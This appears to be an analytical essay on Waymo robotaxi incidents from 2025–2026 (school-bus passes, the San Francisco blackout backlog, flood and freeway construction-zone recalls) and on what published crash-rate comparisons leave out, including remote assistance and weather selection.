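Failures that do not end in a crash can reveal a problem sooner. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping for school buses, even though the buses' red lights were still flashing. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes from the start of the school year to December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

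The software had changed, but the streets and buses were familiar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars were already programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Perception worked, but there was a fault in how prediction and planning interacted. The fault affected all 3,067 driverless cars, and an update in November corrected it.

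Millions of earlier miles had not revealed the problem, because the cars were running an earlier version of the software. The result of a test on unknown routes likewise applies only to the software version that the tester froze.

Incidents continued after the update. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to check whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Audacy reports another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March.

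### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the junction.

Waymo's cars had encountered dark traffic lights before and treat them as four-way stops. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) attributes the delays to the scale of the outage. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, quotes the same account, in which the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

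A small overload is enough to cause long delays. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 25 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and a new request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Waiting cars also block others, and Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another.

The remote assistance service, which every Waymo car in the city relied on, was overloaded. Waymo suspended its ride service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in phases. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it then began sending the whole fleet more information about outages. Testing one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would not have exposed the problem, because the remote staff would have answered straight away. Testing for this kind of failure requires running many cars at once or cutting off remote assistance.

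### Flooded roads

The flood that led to Waymo's recall in spring 2026 happened in a new city, San Antonio, where Waymo had begun carrying a limited number of riders at the start of the year. An empty car detected the water but drove into it, and the flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

The fault was in planning, and the recall covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of its system. A few dozen cars driving in a rainy Texas spring had exposed a weakness that thousands of cars elsewhere also had, without an incident of this kind. Finding such weaknesses is one benefit of entering new places, but the new city's residents share the road with the cars while this happens.

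The first weather and map restrictions were already in place when Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio. But cars got stuck in San Francisco during a November storm, which suggests the fix was incomplete.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's construction-zone failures began with new closures on familiar freeways in Phoenix, where its cars have driven more driverless miles than anywhere else. According to NHTSA's recall report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception failure and the second is a planning failure. The recall covered the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. They received new software in the second half of June,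 and freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency stressed that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

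Both sides of the dispute over maps could cite this case. The cars entered closures that no permanent map would contain, which supports the view that companies should put live perception first. But Waymo's perception still missed some of the closures after hundreds of millions of miles of practice, and a car with no local preparation would have had nothing else to rely on. Part of the June remedy was to give the cars better advance information about planned roadworks.

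### What the crash rates leave out

None of these failures affects the crash rates much. No car hit anything in the events behind the school-bus recall, and blocking a junction is not a crash. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, so the construction-zone incidents would not appear in it even if somebody had been hurt.

Companies also choose where they drive, so the 15 areas are not a random sample of American cities. Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas who studies autonomous vehicles, told Texas Public Radio that permissive rules brought them to Austin and that mild weather may have helped them expand. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its crash figures have no appreciable snow. Denver's first winter with public riders is just beginning.

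Within a city, a company can also keep its cars off the road when conditions are bad, while the human crash rate includes people who drive through storms. This probably has little effect on the overall comparison. If 2% of human miles are driven in severe weather, where the crash rate is five times as high, a car that drives as well as people but stays off the road in storms would seem about 7% safer, which is too little to explain a reduction of 82%. Keeping cars off the road matters more for claims about unfamiliar conditions, because those are when the cars stop driving.

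Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, a measure that does not depend on whether its cars carry passengers.

Differences in reporting affect human crash rates most. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower. Teoh and colleagues warn that nobody can keep reading the companies' crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow.

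Remote assistance is the hardest of these biases to remove. Waymo's remote staff can give a car information or suggest a path, and a roadside team fetches it if it is still stuck, as a company manager explained in CBS News' *Waymo eyes public launch of robotaxis in Denver*. The crash rate therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars and the staff. If cars in a new city send help requests three times as often as those in Phoenix, their crash rate could still match Phoenix's even though they handle the streets less well on their own. PerceptOR's testers dealt with this problem two decades ago by measuring the data exchanged between operator and robot per unit of distance. The equivalent for a robotaxi service would be help requests per thousand miles, by city and by month since the first driverless ride.
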